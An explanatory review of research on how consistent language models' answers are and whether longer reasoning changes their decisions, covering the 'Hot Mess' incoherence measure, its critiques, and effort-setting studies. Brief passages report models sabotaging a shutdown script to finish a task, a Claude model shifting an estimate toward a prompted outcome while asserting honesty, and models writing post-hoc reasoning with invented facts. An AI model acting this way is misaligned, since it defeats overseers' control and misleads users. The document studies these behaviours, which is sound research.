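A language model can make two different choices from the same prompt because it picks each piece of text partly at random. A logical inductor's prices settle as it computes for longer, but no theorem guarantees that a model's choices settle when it writes more before answering. Researchers therefore measure a model's consistency by asking it the same question many times and checking how much the answers agree.

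### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into two parts:

> error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, so a model that makes the same mistake every time has high bias. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's incoherence as its variance divided by its error. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every run, while 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

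Suppose a model writes the same piece of code ten times, and each version scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If eight versions pass, the average score is 0.8. That is 0.2 short of the target of 1, so bias² is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and the two add up to the error rate of 0.2.

| Versions that work | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
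| 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The results vary equally in the last two rows, but incoherence is four times as high in the row where eight versions work, because little bias is left there. So a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time.

### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models of several sizes. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questionnaires about AI safety, and collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from the prompt and some from chance.

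On every kind of task, incoherence was higher for questions with longer average reasoning. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run.

They also split the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers were much more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. They found the same pattern in the software repairs when they compared runs with fewer actions to runs with more.

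Incoherence was higher when a model happened to reason for longer, but giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced it for every model except Sonnet 4. The larger budget also improved accuracy.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so incoherence tended to rise, though this trend was noisy. The pattern was clearer in tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, that the researchers trained to imitate a program searching step by step for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

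Combining several answers also reduces incoherence. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. For example, with a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.04 and incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. A model that acts in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

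### Accidents or misaligned goals

Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In a blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals and about reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

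*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent, although it hardly ever errs and might pursue its goals very effectively. The measure would also count a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to everything. The post also argues that the tiny models' bias came from a lack of skill, so we can learn little from it about a capable system whose goals differ from its developers'.

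Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that having the nearly unbiased model would be much better. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The team accepted that its wording had caused confusion and that it had overstated some implications for alignment. The current version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

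The critics have the stronger argument about misalignment. Nearly all the tasks had known right answers, and a model that hid a goal during testing would make no errors to divide into bias and variance.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a further problem in the score's arithmetic. They calculated that, over nine answers to a question with three options, a model that is right eight times scores 1.000, the maximum. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times scores 0.125, and one that splits its answers evenly among the options scores 0.940.

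For a set of questions, the incoherence score is the total variance divided by the total error, so it can rise simply because a model learns to answer questions it used to get wrong every time. The three coding tests in the table above have a total variance of 0.32 and a total error of 2.0, so their joint incoherence is 0.16. If a larger model always passed the first test and performed the same on the others, the total variance would stay the same, but the total error would fall to 1.0 and incoherence would double to 0.32.

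Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of inconsistency to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families, even on the hardest questions. This undermines the claim that larger models are often less consistent.

The link with reasoning length is better supported. Models are less accurate on questions that draw long reasoning, and lower accuracy tends to lower the score, but the score still rose. Short and long answers to the same question were about equally accurate, so the higher score for the long answers should mean that they vary more.

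Variation between runs isn't always a fault, however. A model may read an ambiguous question in different ways, or have no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a task. The sabotage largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

To reduce both problems, they wrote 175 short, clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. Across 20 runs per question, 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions. Sonnet 4's inconsistent answers about disconnection may therefore be partly due to indifference. But most of the 16 models ran with no reasoning and the rest at low effort, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would stay consistent if they reasoned at length.

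### Does length cause the errors?

Harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so length and errors would be correlated even if length had no effect. Gema and colleagues' natural design avoids this problem by comparing several answers to the same question, but it doesn't remove differences between runs.

Suppose a model starts well in 80 per cent of runs, and in those runs it writes 1,000 tokens and is right 95 per cent of the time. In the other runs, it makes an early mistake, writes 5,000 tokens trying to recover, and is right 30 per cent of the time. The long answers are right far less often, but forcing the model to stop at 1,000 tokens wouldn't prevent the early mistakes and might prevent some of the recoveries.

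Real models show a similar pattern. *Re²* (2026) reports an experiment with 128 answers to each problem. The cases examined suggested that longer answers typically came from early mistakes, such as following the wrong approach, and that the model rarely recovered from them however much it wrote.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing pairs of answers from the same model to the same question. Both answers in a pair followed the same plan, but one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. In one small Qwen3 model, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but in the matched pairs length had about zero effect on accuracy. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers to a set of mathematics problems were only half a percentage point less accurate than the shorter ones.

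Longer answers did help one family of models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, by about two percentage points. In that family, longer answers succeeded more often when they contained extra checking, but not when they only added elaboration. Wang and Reid kept only pairs with the same plan, so their method misses any case in which further reasoning led a model to change its plan, which is one way a larger budget could change a decision.

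Selection can also make long reasoning look better than it is. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had promised money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In most models, longer answers were less biased towards the good cause. But models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate favoured the bad cause, so the long answers included more runs that had started that way. Claude models were also less biased at higher reasoning settings. This is better evidence that more reasoning reduces bias, because the researchers chose the settings.

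Some runs get worse as they continue. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) checked what a model would answer at successive points in its reasoning and found runs that reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Stopping each run at its first correct answer would have improved accuracy, but only someone who already knew the answer could apply that rule.

The effect of length also depends on how hard the question is. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy stays high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones, almost regardless of length. On questions that a model solves only some of the time, accuracy peaks when the answer is about as long as a typical correct one, or slightly shorter. A test made up mostly of easy and impossible questions would hide this effect.

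### What the effort setting changes

Researchers use "more reasoning" for several different comparisons, each with its own weakness:

| Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| One model at different settings | The setting may barely change the length, or may change other things too |
| Long and short answers at one setting | An early mistake can cause both the length and the error |
| A model trained to reason and one that wasn't | The models differ in their training as well |

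Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, measured the gap between the reasoning that a user requests and the reasoning a model does. The study gave seven models 30 management decisions designed to trigger human biases, such as letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. All requests went through one service that accepts a maximum number of reasoning tokens. The table shows the average number that four of the models used:

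| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The requested token limits were a poor guide to how much any of the four models reasoned. Raising Claude's limit eightfold increased its reasoning by only 42 per cent. GPT-5.1 accepts effort levels instead of token limits, and all three limits above zero produced the same amount of reasoning. Reasoning couldn't be switched off in the other two models, and one of them, R1, exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79 per cent of calls.

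Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. A one-line instruction to restate the numbers in the prompt lowered the influence of irrelevant numbers on all five questions that tested this, though five questions are too few to rule out chance.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, also found that the setting had little effect on length. They gave OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B six kinds of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about causes, at low, medium and high effort. Earlier work had found that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. Hu and Wang found that effort didn't change this match. Across the six tasks, the correlation between the models' reasoning length and people's response times was about 0.89 at every level.

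But the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote either. On arithmetic, they wrote about as much at high effort as at low. On tasks that drew longer reasoning, the change was larger but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang infer that the setting limits how much a model can write, while the model's training determines how much it writes on a particular problem.

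The small change in length is the firmer finding. As Hu and Wang point out, a stable match with human response times is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the reasoning. Their statistical tests for an effect of effort were also inconclusive. Raising the limit would test the ceiling more directly, by showing whether only the answers that had reached the old limit get longer.

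Hu and Wang made 48 comparisons between easier and harder arithmetic problems, and in 47 of them the models wrote more on the harder ones. This counts against the conclusion of Ivan Vankov and colleagues that GPT-OSS-120B might simply have learned to be wordy. They had found that effort made little difference to the model's accuracy on five of six tasks, and that it wrote lengthy reasoning even for 2 + 2.

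The setting can still affect decisions on other tasks. In the tests where the model had to infer a request's harmful purpose, GPT-OSS-120B responded safely much more often at medium effort than at low. Hu and Wang's conclusion also may not apply to Claude, because Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt, where it could affect the answer before the model has written any reasoning.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

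A budget can change a decision through reasoning only if the reasoning helps make the decision, and sometimes the model has largely decided beforehand. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple classifier could predict the final answer from a model's internal state before the reasoning began. When the researchers altered that state to favour a different answer, the model often switched to it and wrote reasoning to match, inventing facts or drawing a conclusion that didn't follow. Consistent with this, Ri and colleagues found that a model's first reasoning token usually reveals whether it will refuse a request.

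Other experiments show that the answer forms during the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after each step and asked for its answer. The answer was available early in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and it emerged gradually over the steps. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), deleting failed attempts from a model's reasoning substantially raised its accuracy, so what the model had already written affected what it did next.

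These results are compatible. Changing the internal state shows that a model's starting point influences the answer, and editing the text shows that the reasoning does too. How much each one matters probably depends on the task. A model can lean towards yes or no as soon as it has read a request, but it can't usually produce the result of a long calculation without working through it.

Betley and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the number of spots on the giraffes, and an answer below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. The model first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating that its answer was honest. The prompt gave it a preference for a low number, but it needed further reasoning to reach one. If it had stopped at its first estimate, the money would have gone to the bad cause. This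 is only one run, though, and on average Claude models showed less of this bias at higher reasoning settings.

### An experiment that would isolate the budget

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, assigned reasoning lengths at random. Seven models answered 45 questions under five conditions, ranging from no written reasoning to unlimited reasoning. On questions with no reliable way to judge the odds, such as one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas, longer assigned reasoning reduced accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Questions with definite answers showed no such loss.

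The size of this effect is uncertain, because accuracy on an ethical dilemma depends on the scoring rules, and the two weakest models lost no accuracy or even gained some. The effect reversed when Bogdan compared the answers by the number of steps the models actually wrote. The same experiment can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the researcher analyses assigned or actual length.

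An experiment that isolated the budget would also need to keep everything else about the model and prompt the same:

1. Use one model and one prompt, and let the software running the model enforce the limit without telling the model about it. A second group of runs could tell the model its limit, to measure what that knowledge does.
2. Assign many closely spaced limits at random, with at least 30 runs per question at each limit. A choice that flips at a threshold could otherwise change and change back between two settings.
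3. Record the tokens each run uses, but compare the runs by their assigned limits. Measure how often two runs disagree as well as how often they are right.
4. Copy some unfinished runs. Make some copies answer at once and let the others continue, so that an early mistake is present in both groups.
5. Give a further group of copies the same amount of irrelevant text before they answer, to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of length.

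The assigned limits can also be used to estimate how extra tokens affect accuracy. If a higher limit adds 500 tokens on average and raises accuracy by two percentage points, the gain is four points per 1,000 tokens. This estimate is valid only if the limit affects the answer solely through the amount of reasoning, so the limit has to stay out of the prompt.

Outside researchers could run this experiment on open models, whose reasoning they can stop, copy and edit. With Claude and GPT models, they usually see only a summary of the reasoning, so they would need the developers' help to copy and edit the full reasoning.
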